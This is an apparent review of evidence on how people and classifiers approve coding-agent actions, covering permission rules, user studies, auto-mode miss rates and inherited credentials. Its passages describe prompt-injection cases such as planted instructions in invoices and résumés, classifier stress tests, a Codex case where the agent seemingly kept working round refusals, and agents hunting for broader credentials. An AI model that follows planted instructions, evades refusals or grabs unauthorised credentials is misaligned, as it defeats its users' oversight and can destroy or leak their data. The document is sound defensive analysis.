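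Both interpretations could be true of the same person. An experienced user may quickly notice when the agent is wasting time but miss one dangerous command among hundreds. The study supports Anthropic's claim that many users stay involved after they turn off prompts, but it doesn't show that their involvement prevents the harm prompts are meant to prevent.

### What developers put in their settings files

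UpGuard (2026), a company that sells security services, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. Each file lists the permissions a developer has given the agent for one project. UpGuard counted how many files had a rule allowing every use of certain commands.

| Allow rule | Share of files | What the agent can do without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Any `find` command | 29.0% | Search for files, and run another command on the results |
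| Any `rm` command | 22.2% | Delete files and folders |
| Any `curl` command | 21.3% | Download from or upload to any web address |
| Any `git push` | 19.7% | Send code to a remote repository |
| Any Python | 14.5% | Run any Python script |
| Any Node.js | 14.4% | Run any JavaScript program |
| Any `bash` command | 2.6% | Run any shell command |

UpGuard treats the `find` rule as a way to run arbitrary code, because one of the command's options runs any other program. Many developers who would have hesitated to allow all of Python may have allowed `find` without much thought, since the rule looks like permission to search.

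In UpGuard's data, 32.6% of files let the agent stage any change for saving in the project's history, 24.5% let it record the change, and 19.7% let it push the result to a remote repository. Together, these permissions let an agent publish altered code without asking anyone. UpGuard doesn't report how many files contained all three, but the share can't be more than 19.7%. The company also warns that a push rule may reach the developer's other repositories, including those of an employer.

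Only 1.1% of the files contained any deny rule, though deny rules are easy to add and powerful. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. One line that denies `git push` would therefore override any number of lines that allow it.

However, the 1.1% probably understates how many developers had deny rules in force. UpGuard looked only at `settings.local.json`, where Claude Code keeps personal overrides and saved approvals. Developers can also put deny rules in a file shared with the team or in one that applies to all their projects, and UpGuard would have missed those. Clicking "don't ask again" saves an approval, so `settings.local.json` fills up with allow rules during ordinary work, whereas someone has to decide to write a deny rule.

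The developers didn't necessarily choose how broad their rules were. UpGuard explains that Claude Code offers to save a rule after a user has repeatedly allowed similar actions. A useful rule has to cover small variations in the command, and the agent sometimes suggested allowing a command with any arguments. Some of the rules in the files are therefore Claude Code's suggestions, which users accepted.

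The sample is also unusual because developers don't normally publish `settings.local.json`, which is meant to stay on their own machines. Those who did may have been less experienced than average or working on hobby projects, and company repositories are mostly private. The files also don't record whether the agent ran in a container. UpGuard would need to know how many of those agents could access something valuable to justify calling the 22.2% figure shocking.

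### Why shares of files, users and sessions don't compare

UpGuard and Anthropic measured different things, which may explain why their figures seem to disagree. UpGuard found that 14.5% of files allowed any Python, while Anthropic reports that 43% of users had an interpreter rule. UpGuard obscures the difference by often writing "users" when it has counted files, as when it describes 4,101 files as 4,101 users.

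A large share of developers can have a broad rule even if only a small share of settings files contain one, because a developer may have a separate file for each project and the rule in just one of them. Suppose every developer has four projects and each file has a 14.5% chance of allowing any Python, independently of the others. Then about 47% of developers would have the rule somewhere. The true figure in this example would be lower, because the chances aren't really independent: a person who writes one broad rule is likely to write another.

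The two sources also counted different things at different times. Anthropic counted rules that users had created by hand, while UpGuard's files mixed these with saved approvals. UpGuard published in January, and Anthropic's figure is for June. If the share of users with a hand-made rule grew at the rate Anthropic reports over that whole period, it would have been roughly 30% in January.

Counting sessions also gives more weight to heavy users. If one of ten developers runs 30 sessions in a week, all in bypass mode, and the other nine run ten each with prompts on, bypass mode accounts for 25% of the sessions but only 10% of the developers. If each of the other nine had tried bypass mode once the year before, the share of developers who had ever used it would be 100%. All three figures are correct, but only the share of sessions is much use for estimating how often agents run without prompts,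 and even it counts a two-minute session the same as an overnight one.

Full auto-approval did not necessarily decline between February, when experienced users used it in 40% of sessions, and August, when 25% of sessions started in bypass mode. The 40% applies only to the most active users, and Anthropic introduced auto mode between the two reports, which gave people who disliked prompts another way to avoid them.

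### Written prohibitions and enforced ones

Deny rules are scarce, but many developers write prohibitions in plain language in the project's CLAUDE.md file. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) covers open-source projects that were at least 18 months old and had at least two contributors. Of the 2,525 repositories configured for Claude Code, 96% contained a file of written instructions and only 16% contained a settings file. Settings files can cover things other than permissions, so 16% is a generous estimate of how many projects shared enforced limits.

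Claude Code often has no setting that could enforce a security rule written in a CLAUDE.md file. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, tested this on 481 public CLAUDE.md files retrieved in August. A program found 4,661 passages containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not", and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. For each rule, the model judged whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce it without extra code. Two security practitioners independently checked 180 of the passages.

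Under the strictest standard, a matching control had to cover a rule's action, its target, any condition and whoever had to approve the action, without also blocking many safe actions. Only 4.4% of the rules had such a control. Under looser standards, the share was about 14% when a person judged the matches and about 17% when the language model did. On a second collection of files, the model's figure was 25%.

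A developer who writes "do not run rails credentials" can add a deny rule for that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no equivalent, because permission rules match commands and file paths and can't inspect what a file contains. A deny rule also can't express an instruction to publish a package only when making a release, because it would block publication every time. Developers can't easily tell from an instruction's wording whether a permission rule could enforce it, and Claude Code doesn't report which instructions it can enforce.

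The language model classified a third of the security rules as concerning authorisation or approval, such as who may do something and when. Only about 7% of these had a matching control, compared with 31% of the rules about destructive commands. Yan treats this breakdown as exploratory because the model and a human reviewer often put rules in different categories. Still, it makes sense that a list of command patterns would work better for blocking deletion than for checking whether an action is authorised.

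Yan's study checked whether a suitable control existed, but not whether the developer had turned it on, so it can't show how many of the enforceable rules were enforced. The developers may also have used scripts or automated checks outside CLAUDE.md. The study still helps explain UpGuard's 1.1%. Neglect accounts for some of the missing deny rules, but many of the limits developers want can't be written as deny rules.

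Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, attempted a broader count across several products. Of 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories, only 31, or 0.5%, declared which tools or permissions the agent could have. The figure for GitHub Actions workflows, files that define automated jobs, was 33%. The comparison is imperfect because many of the agent files are prose instructions with no standard way to declare permissions. Madatha calls the result indicative and warns that a few errors by the program that read the files could change it noticeably. The paper also promotes a governance tool that Madatha built.

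Madatha also found that 58% of the agent configuration files had only one commit in their project's history, so nobody had recorded a change since adding them. This is partly because the files were young, with a median age of four months, but it still fits UpGuard's observation that broad permissions tend to stay once added.

### Evidence from Codex and Cursor

OpenAI has published much less evidence on permissions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside the company allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox, but gave no number. They also found a configuration file that always allowed the agent to launch a second copy of Codex with approvals and the sandbox turned off. Since these users worked for the company that makes Codex, beginners aren't the only ones who grant broad permissions.

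Johnston and colleagues had access to far more Codex data, but the measures they describe are output, task length, running time, reusable instructions and the number of agents running at once. They do not describe how often users approve requests or choose full access.

Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode include at least one interruption for the user. This low rate covers only people who had already chosen automated review, and it doesn't measure how they would answer a prompt.

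Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that in Cursor's usage data the share of agents' work going through without manual review rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. The newsletter describes this as a share of changes in one place and a share of developers in another, so the size of the shift is uncertain. The rise matters because Anthropic lets auto mode edit project files without a classifier check partly on the grounds that developers can review its changes through version control, and that safeguard works only if someone reads the edits.

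## Experiments and surveys on how people answer permission prompts

Three experiments published in 2026 measured how often people refused harmful requests from AI agents, which an approval rate alone doesn't show. People refused about 14% of these requests in one experiment and 76% under the best conditions in another, but the experiments differed so much that the results may not conflict.

### Earlier research on warnings and app permissions

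People tend to respond less to a warning the more often they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed users for three weeks and found that they heeded permission warnings much less by the end. When the warnings' appearance kept changing, the rate at which users heeded them fell more slowly and was still high at the end.

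Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. In the experiments in *The Fog of Warnings*, people who had grown used to ordinary notifications became less responsive to security warnings. The effect was weaker when the warnings looked or worked differently from the notifications. A coding agent typically uses the same kind of prompt for harmless and dangerous commands, so users who often see it for harmless commands could learn to ignore it on the rare occasion that a command is dangerous.

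Research on phone apps found a similar lack of attention. In 2011 Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and users could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. Most survey respondents claimed they had rejected an app at least once because of its permissions, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could give concrete details of a time they had done this.

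An agent's prompt concerns one specific action, which should be easier to judge than a general power on Android's list, such as sending text messages. But the agent's prompts appear in the middle of the work, and a user may see a hundred of them in a day.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

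The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only six that they refused. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

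If either the tester or auto mode could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone stopped 89.0%, so having a person also check every command would have stopped only six more.

The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so if their mistakes were unrelated to auto mode's, they would be expected to refuse about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, rather than six. The commands that got past auto mode may also have been harder than average for people to recognise. If so, people catch fewer of the commands that auto mode misses than their overall refusal rate suggests.

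The result would be very different if auto mode asked the user about suspicious commands instead of blocking them. A command would then be stopped only if both auto mode and the user objected. Going by the testers' answers, that would have happened for only 137 commands, or 13%, which is slightly worse than having the testers review everything without auto mode. The true figure could be higher because an alert might make users more careful, but it would still depend on their attention.

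Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50, and they may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

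The testers were already missing about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, so fatigue explains only a small part of their failure, even if it caused the whole later decline. Showing users fewer prompts might prevent that decline, but it wouldn't by itself make them reliable reviewers. The early misses need another explanation. Perhaps the testers couldn't interpret the commands or had no reason to care.

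### How the test conditions may have affected the result

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose if a command wiped the study environment. Some may have noticed the danger and approved the command anyway because they assumed the environment was disposable. A developer with a week of unsaved work in the folder would have had more reason to stop.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more alert than usual, or less willing to stop and read if they thought the study was measuring their speed. Anthropic also doesn't report how well they knew shell commands. Someone who can't read a command is unlikely to notice that it is dangerous, however attentive they are.

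On the other hand, part of the design probably made the danger easier to spot. The dangerous command replaced the one the agent had actually requested, so it may have been unrelated to the task. In ordinary use, a harmful command is more likely to look like the next step of the task, as when an agent empties a database table to make a test pass. Such commands should be harder for both people and classifiers to catch.

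Anthropic does not report how often either side of the experiment refused harmless commands. The catch rates are hard to interpret without that figure, because a reviewer that refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain auto mode's 89%, since the launch version rarely blocked ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff, though that was an earlier version and the commands were different.

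Finally, Anthropic, which sells auto mode, ran the study. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection tests that Anthropic published alongside it, and the tester experiment needs independent confirmation too.

Even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, less than half of auto mode's rate. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that auto mode catches more clearly dangerous commands than routine human review does. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, because higher stakes could raise that figure and less obvious commands could lower it.

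### Overreach in a simulated day

People who don't write software also have to answer permission prompts. In August, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a scripted assistant through one simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks for Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

The assistant proposed 18 actions, but the day's tasks required only 11. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling. Yan divided the participants into three groups, and each made permission decisions in a different way.

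| Who decided | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, which passed uncertain actions to the participant | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who approved each action let 94.1% of the required actions go ahead. They could therefore usually tell which actions the task needed, and their 59.6% didn't come from refusing everything.

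Every overreach action that ran in the middle row's group had a person's approval, because the model asked the participants about all seven. The participants approved 46% of these actions. If the model had blocked every action it flagged instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have stopped three of the 11 required actions, including the user's ride to the airport.

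The standing rules did worst, although they were meant to let people set limits calmly in advance. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. After adjustment, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action (95% interval 8 to 32 points). The difference from the model-reviewed group was less certain and was not statistically significant after Yan's correction for multiple comparisons.

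The main reason is that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask" rules, which left the decision for later. Under those rules, participants were asked about 199 overreach actions and approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31. Participants had therefore explicitly approved nine in ten of the overreach actions that ran in this group.

Broad categories made it hard to commit to anything stricter than "ask". A rule against spending money would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride the user had requested. This doesn't explain why 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information, since none of the tasks required access to it and "never" wouldn't have interfered with them. But participants didn't know what requests were coming, so keeping the choice open was understandable.

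It is less clear why participants who had written rules approved so many of the requests they were still asked about. People with the strongest objections may have chosen "never" and not been asked again, leaving more permissive people to answer later requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group blocked less overreach overall, even counting the automatic blocks. Writing rules might also have made people feel protected, but they didn't report feeling more in control than the other groups did.

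The study has other weaknesses. Nothing real was at stake, and Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment. The result was similar without them, but the group then had only 16 people. Some of the overreach was also fairly benign. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% agreed to the call to the airport, which many people might welcome from an assistant. Excluding that call raises the group's blocking rate from about 60% to 68%.

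### Why people caught 60% in one study and 14% in another

Yan's participants met bad requests far more often than Anthropic's testers did. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so people had a reason to refuse about once every two or three prompts. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, in some cases after more than 50 ordinary ones. No experiment has varied the share of bad requests while keeping everything else the same, but research on habituation gives good reason to expect that it affects how people answer.

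The wording also differed. Almost anyone can tell what will happen from "Read your private messages", but people may not be able to tell from a shell command, as with the `python3 setup.py` prompt that Zhong and colleagues describe. Careful reading doesn't help much if the prompt leaves out the important information.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the information in a prompt matters by asking 80 volunteers to review 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a prompt that shows only the final step gives the user no reason to refuse.

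Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Another group, who saw the user's original restriction, the exact action, the file's history and a sentence describing the combined effect, approved 24.2%. People who saw the same facts as a simple log in time order approved 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from the extra information rather than its arrangement. With 20 people in each group, the difference between the log and the other detailed display could easily be chance.

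The fuller prompt raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33 and lowered the approval rate for safe requests from 92% to 86%. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. Few developers would accept this for every command, so a detailed prompt makes most sense for a small number of consequential actions.

The third major difference was how people understood their job. Yan told participants to make decisions as the assistant worked, "like supervising a new assistant", and Hossain and colleagues also asked their volunteers to act as reviewers. Anthropic's testers had come for a coding study, and the prompts interrupted it.

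People seem to miss security problems when they are concentrating on another task. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people tasks to do with an agent's help, such as choosing a job candidate, without telling them that the study was about security. In the hiring task, a hidden note in a résumé manipulated the agent's advice. Across nine scenarios, only 8.6% of participants noticed any manipulation of this kind, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts did worse than other people in some scenarios. The experiment concerned deceptive agents rather than permission prompts, so its rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

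Yan's participants also got a preview of six of the seven overreach actions. Before the simulated day began, they answered eight questions about what an assistant should do without asking. The questions covered unrequested purchases, public posts, deletion of old records, and access to bank accounts and private messages. Almost everyone approved the seventh action, the call to the airport, but it was also the least alarming, so the lack of a preview may not be the reason. Still, the same people would probably have achieved less than 59.6% without the preview.

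Ordinary use of a coding agent resembles Anthropic's experiment on all three points: dangerous requests are rare, most prompts show technical commands, and the user is trying to build something. Developers know their own projects and have something to lose, so they could well catch more than 13.6% of dangerous requests. But there is little reason to expect them to catch close to 60% when they review commands one after another.

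### What developers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed another 115. The questions about permissions went to 107 of them. Respondents could choose several descriptions of how they handle permission requests, and 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default.

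About three-quarters of participants said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to approve access that only reads files. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, provided that people can tell from the prompt what kind of request it is.

When asked what they would never allow an agent to do, 61.7% of respondents chose access to sensitive data, 58.9% chose access to email or other personal information, and 56.1% chose root access, which gives a program full control of the machine. Only 23.4% said they would never allow an agent to delete files, though many more said they were reluctant to allow it.

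A third of the respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Another said that with a deadline three hours away, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Several people relied on a sandbox to make this safer, and 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

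If most developers relax in an isolated environment, Anthropic's testers probably relaxed too, since their environment was built for a study. About 31% of survey respondents also said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Both answers suggest that the testers caught fewer dangerous commands than developers would in a valuable codebase.

Refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing what the user objects to. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging, and Codex then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals, though it may have found an acceptable alternative. A prompt usually lets the user refuse only one action, even if they may want to rule out the whole approach.

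Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented. The survey also offered preset answers and relied on self-reported habits, so it is a better guide to people's intentions than to their behaviour.

### How stated care compares with behaviour

The survey contains some signs that people overestimate how careful they are. About 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but 47.7% said they read requests carefully. At least 24 of the 107 respondents therefore said they pay close attention but did not say they read requests carefully. They may focus on a file name or the first word of a command, as many respondents reported doing, but they would then miss a harmful option later in the line.

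Comparing 47.7% with the testers' 13.6% shows that a claim to read carefully isn't enough to establish that someone would catch a dangerous request. It doesn't show that most people who make this claim read carelessly, because the figures come from different people in different situations, and a careful reader can still fail to understand a command.

Better evidence comes from studies that compared what the same people said and did. Before Yan's simulated day, 35 participants who would later write their own rules said which example actions the assistant should never take. Those actions later came up 56 times under an "ask" rule, and the participants approved them 24 times. Seventeen of the 35 reversed at least one "never" this way. They may have had good reasons, since a specific request can look different from a general example, but their stated limits didn't predict their decisions very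 well.

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could perceive AI risks, but only 8.6% perceived the attack they faced. Felt and colleagues found a similar gap on Android, where many more people claimed to have acted on a permission warning than could describe doing so.

This matters most for the actions that developers say they would never allow. A limit that exists only in the user's head works if they see the request, understand it and remember the limit. It fails if a standing rule lets the command run without a prompt. Someone who would never knowingly grant access to sensitive data may have allowed all Python commands months earlier, and so may already have given scripts that access.

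What people report about fatigue matches their behavior fairly well. A third of respondents said they had become less careful, and Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Respondents were describing a change over months, while the testers' decline happened within a single session, so users may start each day less careful than they once were and become even less careful as the day goes on.

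### How often automated review fails

Automated reviewers also miss actions they should block. Auto mode missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands in the tester experiment, and its launch version missed 17% of a small set of real overreach cases. Neither figure is a general miss rate, because the rate depends heavily on which actions the test includes.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had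 caught.

Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier could miss less in real use, but it could also miss more if the danger depends on what the user meant. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent stress test, AmPermBench, in which auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because it didn't review edits to project files.

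Users may have an advantage in ambiguous cases because they know which database or folder they meant. Anthropic's tester experiment couldn't measure this advantage because its commands were clearly dangerous whatever the task. Its testers' poor results are consistent with Anthropic's advice to keep human review for sensitive operations. This is because someone checking one important change, with the relevant facts available, is more like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers than like a developer answering the fiftieth prompt of a session. Even with the fullest information, though, those volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

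## Which credentials and live systems agents can reach

If a user or classifier misses a harmful command, the damage depends on the agent's credentials. A command to delete a database fails if the agent has no login for that database. But agents often have logins that nobody chose to give them, because they run as the user, who is already signed in to many services.

### How agents inherit authority

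Suppose a developer signs in to her company's cloud account on Monday to check a bill, then starts a coding agent on Tuesday to fix a failing test. The cloud provider's command-line tool saved her login in her home folder, so any cloud commands the agent runs will work under that login. She never decided to give the agent access to the account, and she may have forgotten that she is still signed in.

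A new program normally runs under the same user account as the program that launched it. It also receives a copy of that program's environment variables, which are named settings that often include passwords and tokens. The harness gets this account and these variables from the terminal, and the agent's commands get them from the harness.

Many harnesses run skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, directly on the user's machine. A skill run this way gets the same access as the harness, without anyone authorising each credential. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "ambient authority" in their study of skills, *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*.

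| Where the credential is | Why the agent can use it | What would keep the agent from using it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Its commands receive a copy | Starting the agent without them |
| Saved cloud logins | The cloud tool reuses the login for later commands | Signing out, or hiding the home folder |
| SSH keys | The user's programs can read the key files | Hiding the key files and any program that holds an unlocked key |
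| Browser sessions | The browser stays signed in | A separate browser profile |
| Project files such as `.env` | The agent works in that folder | Keeping live credentials out of the project |
| MCP servers | The server uses its own key when the agent calls it | Disconnecting the server or giving it a weaker key |

Ordinary file permissions do little to stop an agent from reading credentials, because they protect users from one another, and the agent's commands run under the user's own account. On Linux, for example, Claude Code stores its keys and tokens in a file that only the user's account can open. The agent's commands can open it too, unless a sandbox or another rule blocks them.

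### Why a sandbox doesn't make a token less powerful

Services accept most tokens from anyone who presents them, so the container in the earlier database example did nothing to protect the customer records.

An agent can perform any operation that one of its available credentials permits on a service it can contact. A sandbox can limit which credentials the agent can use by hiding files, and which services it can contact by blocking sites, but it doesn't change what each credential permits. To reduce those permissions, someone has to change them at the service or issue a weaker credential.

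If the network is off, as in Codex's default sandbox, the agent can't use a token until it gets network access. But if a task needs a database, the sandbox has to allow connections to it, and the agent can then delete records as well as read them if its token permits deletion.

Isolation is better at preventing theft of a credential than at limiting what an agent does with it. Claude Code's cloud sessions, for example, keep the user's real GitHub credential outside the virtual machine. A proxy adds the credential to the agent's requests and rejects some of them, such as requests to delete a branch (a separate line of work in a project). However, Anthropic lets GitHub decide which branches the session can update, based on the access the user connected. If that access can bypass a rule protecting the main branch, the agent can bypass the rule too.

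Some tokens work only together with a secret key held by the program they were issued to. *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends these tokens as a protection against theft, because a stolen copy is useless without the key. But they don't stop an agent from misusing a token it is supposed to have.

### Scope, lifetime and separation of duties

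A credential's scope is the set of operations it permits and the resources they apply to. One credential might only allow reading the logs of a single job, while another might allow administering a whole cloud account. NIST warns that API keys, the fixed codes that programs use to identify themselves to a service, typically give access to everything the service offers.

Some credentials expire after an hour, and others work until someone revokes them. A short lifetime mainly limits the harm from stolen or forgotten credentials. It does little to prevent mistakes during the task, since an agent can empty a database table within seconds of receiving a one-hour token.

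Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no identity can complete a consequential action alone. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, suggests roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". For example, one agent could read logs and web pages, where an attacker might plant instructions, but be unable to change anything. A second agent could make changes without reading that material.

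This works only if the agents have different credentials and the second one doesn't automatically do what the first one tells it. The guidance describes an invented company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. Other agents gradually begin to trust its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took the actions.

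Broad permissions can also give an agent's users more power than they are supposed to have. In another invented case, an agent that installs security patches can write to the whole file system. A malicious insider outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that the insider couldn't have deleted directly.

### The same task with two credentials

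Suppose a company's nightly invoice export has failed, and an engineer asks an agent to find out why and fix it. The disk is full, and it holds the only copies of last year's exports. The right solution is to enlarge the disk and rerun the job.

In one version, the agent uses the engineer's administrator profile, which relies on a long-lived key. In the other, it uses a role that expires after an hour and can only read the job's logs and settings. No prompt or classifier intervenes in either.

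| What the agent attempts | Administrator profile | One-hour, read-only role |
|---|---|---|
| Read the log and find the cause | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Enlarge the disk and rerun the job | Succeeds | Cloud service refuses |
| Delete last year's exports to free space | Succeeds | Cloud service refuses |
| Follow a planted instruction to create a new administrator | Succeeds | Cloud service refuses |
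| Send the log to an outside site that the network rules allow | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Use a copy of the credential the next day | Succeeds unless someone has revoked it | Fails |

The read-only role prevents the worst outcomes, but the agent can't finish the job with it. The engineer has to either enlarge the disk herself or issue a second role with permission to enlarge it, then rerun the job under that role.

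The narrow role also offers little protection if the agent can still reach the administrator profile. Cloud tools often store several profiles together, and adding one option to a command can be enough to switch between them. An agent whose request has failed may well look for another way to do the task. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The engineer should therefore run the agent in an environment where only the narrow role is available.

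Most developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they would never give an agent root access. But an agent running on a laptop with an administrator's saved cloud login has comparable power over the cloud account.

### Mail, payment and work accounts that are already signed in

When a user signs in to a website, the browser stores a session cookie, a small piece of data that it sends with each later request to keep the user signed in. A computer-use agent that controls that browser doesn't need to find a token, because the site treats the agent's clicks as the user's.

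A signed-in browser session usually lets an agent do anything the user can do in that account. A service can issue a program a token that only allows it to read mail, but someone signed in to a webmail page can read, send and delete messages. Access to a mail account can also give access to other accounts, because many sites send password-reset links by email. If an online shop has the user's card saved, the agent may be able to spend money there. At work, one login often opens many of an employer's applications, so a browser that is open for a travel booking may also give access to customer records or payroll.

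Some sites ask for a password or a code from the user's phone before a payment. This check applies whatever harness the agent uses, but it relies on the user's attention. NIST compares frequent requests from agents to an attack in which criminals send repeated login notifications until the victim approves one. A user expecting an agent to buy a train ticket may likewise confirm the wrong purchase.

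Agents can also ask for credentials they don't already have. MCP lets a server request more information from the user during a task, and NIST points out that the server could ask for a password. The protocol warns against using this feature for sensitive information, but a user who wants the task finished may still enter a password.

Users can reduce an agent's reach by signing its browser in to only the accounts it needs. An agent that books flights needs the airline's site but probably doesn't need work email. The agent can still do anything the airline account allows, and the site may not be able to tell the agent from its owner. Standards bodies are working on agent credentials that stay linked to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as early. NIST expects people to keep sharing their own logins until the secure option is also the easy option.

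### What audits have measured

Most available figures count leaked credentials or the kinds of credentials that tools require. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a safer way for agents to sign in to services, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers. The analysis found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without sharing a password.

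These figures suggest that people who connect agents to outside services often have to give them the riskier kind of credential. But they count published servers, not installed ones, so a server nobody uses counts as much as a popular one. They also don't show what each credential permits, so a fixed key for a weather service would count the same as one for a customer database, although a thief could do far more with the second.

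The paper also cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. The same survey counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets of all kinds in 2025, so MCP files add little to the much older problem of leaked secrets, at least in public code. The number of MCP files with working credentials on people's own machines would matter more for an agent's reach, because the agent can use those credentials without any leak.

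Chen and colleagues studied credential leaks through skills. They took a random sample of 17,022 skills from a marketplace, searched them for credential problems, and ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials. They confirmed problems in 520 skills (3.1%), of which 437 were careless and 83 were malicious.

The most common mistake was printing a credential while debugging, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills. In an ordinary program, the output might appear only on the developer's screen. But when an agent runs the script, the harness passes the output to the model, so the credential enters the conversation, and anyone who can question the agent may be able to retrieve it. In sandbox tests, Chen and colleagues found that the leaks in 466 of the 520 skills were exploitable.

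The share of skills that can reach credentials is probably much higher than 3.1%, because the study deliberately left out skills that used a credential openly and for their stated purpose. A skill that manages a cloud account, for example, has to be able to use that account. The study also didn't weight its sample by how many people installed each skill.

Lakera, which sells AI security products, found credentials in the same kind of Claude Code settings file that UpGuard examined for broad permissions. When a user approves a command, the file can save its exact text, including any token or password in it. Developers may then publish the file by accident when they publish the project on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

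Lakera monitored about 46,500 packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. Thirty-three files, across 30 packages, contained credentials, including tokens for GitHub and npm, live credentials for outside services, and passwords for test accounts. The owner of an exposed credential has to replace it, because copies of the published version remain even if a later version removes the file.

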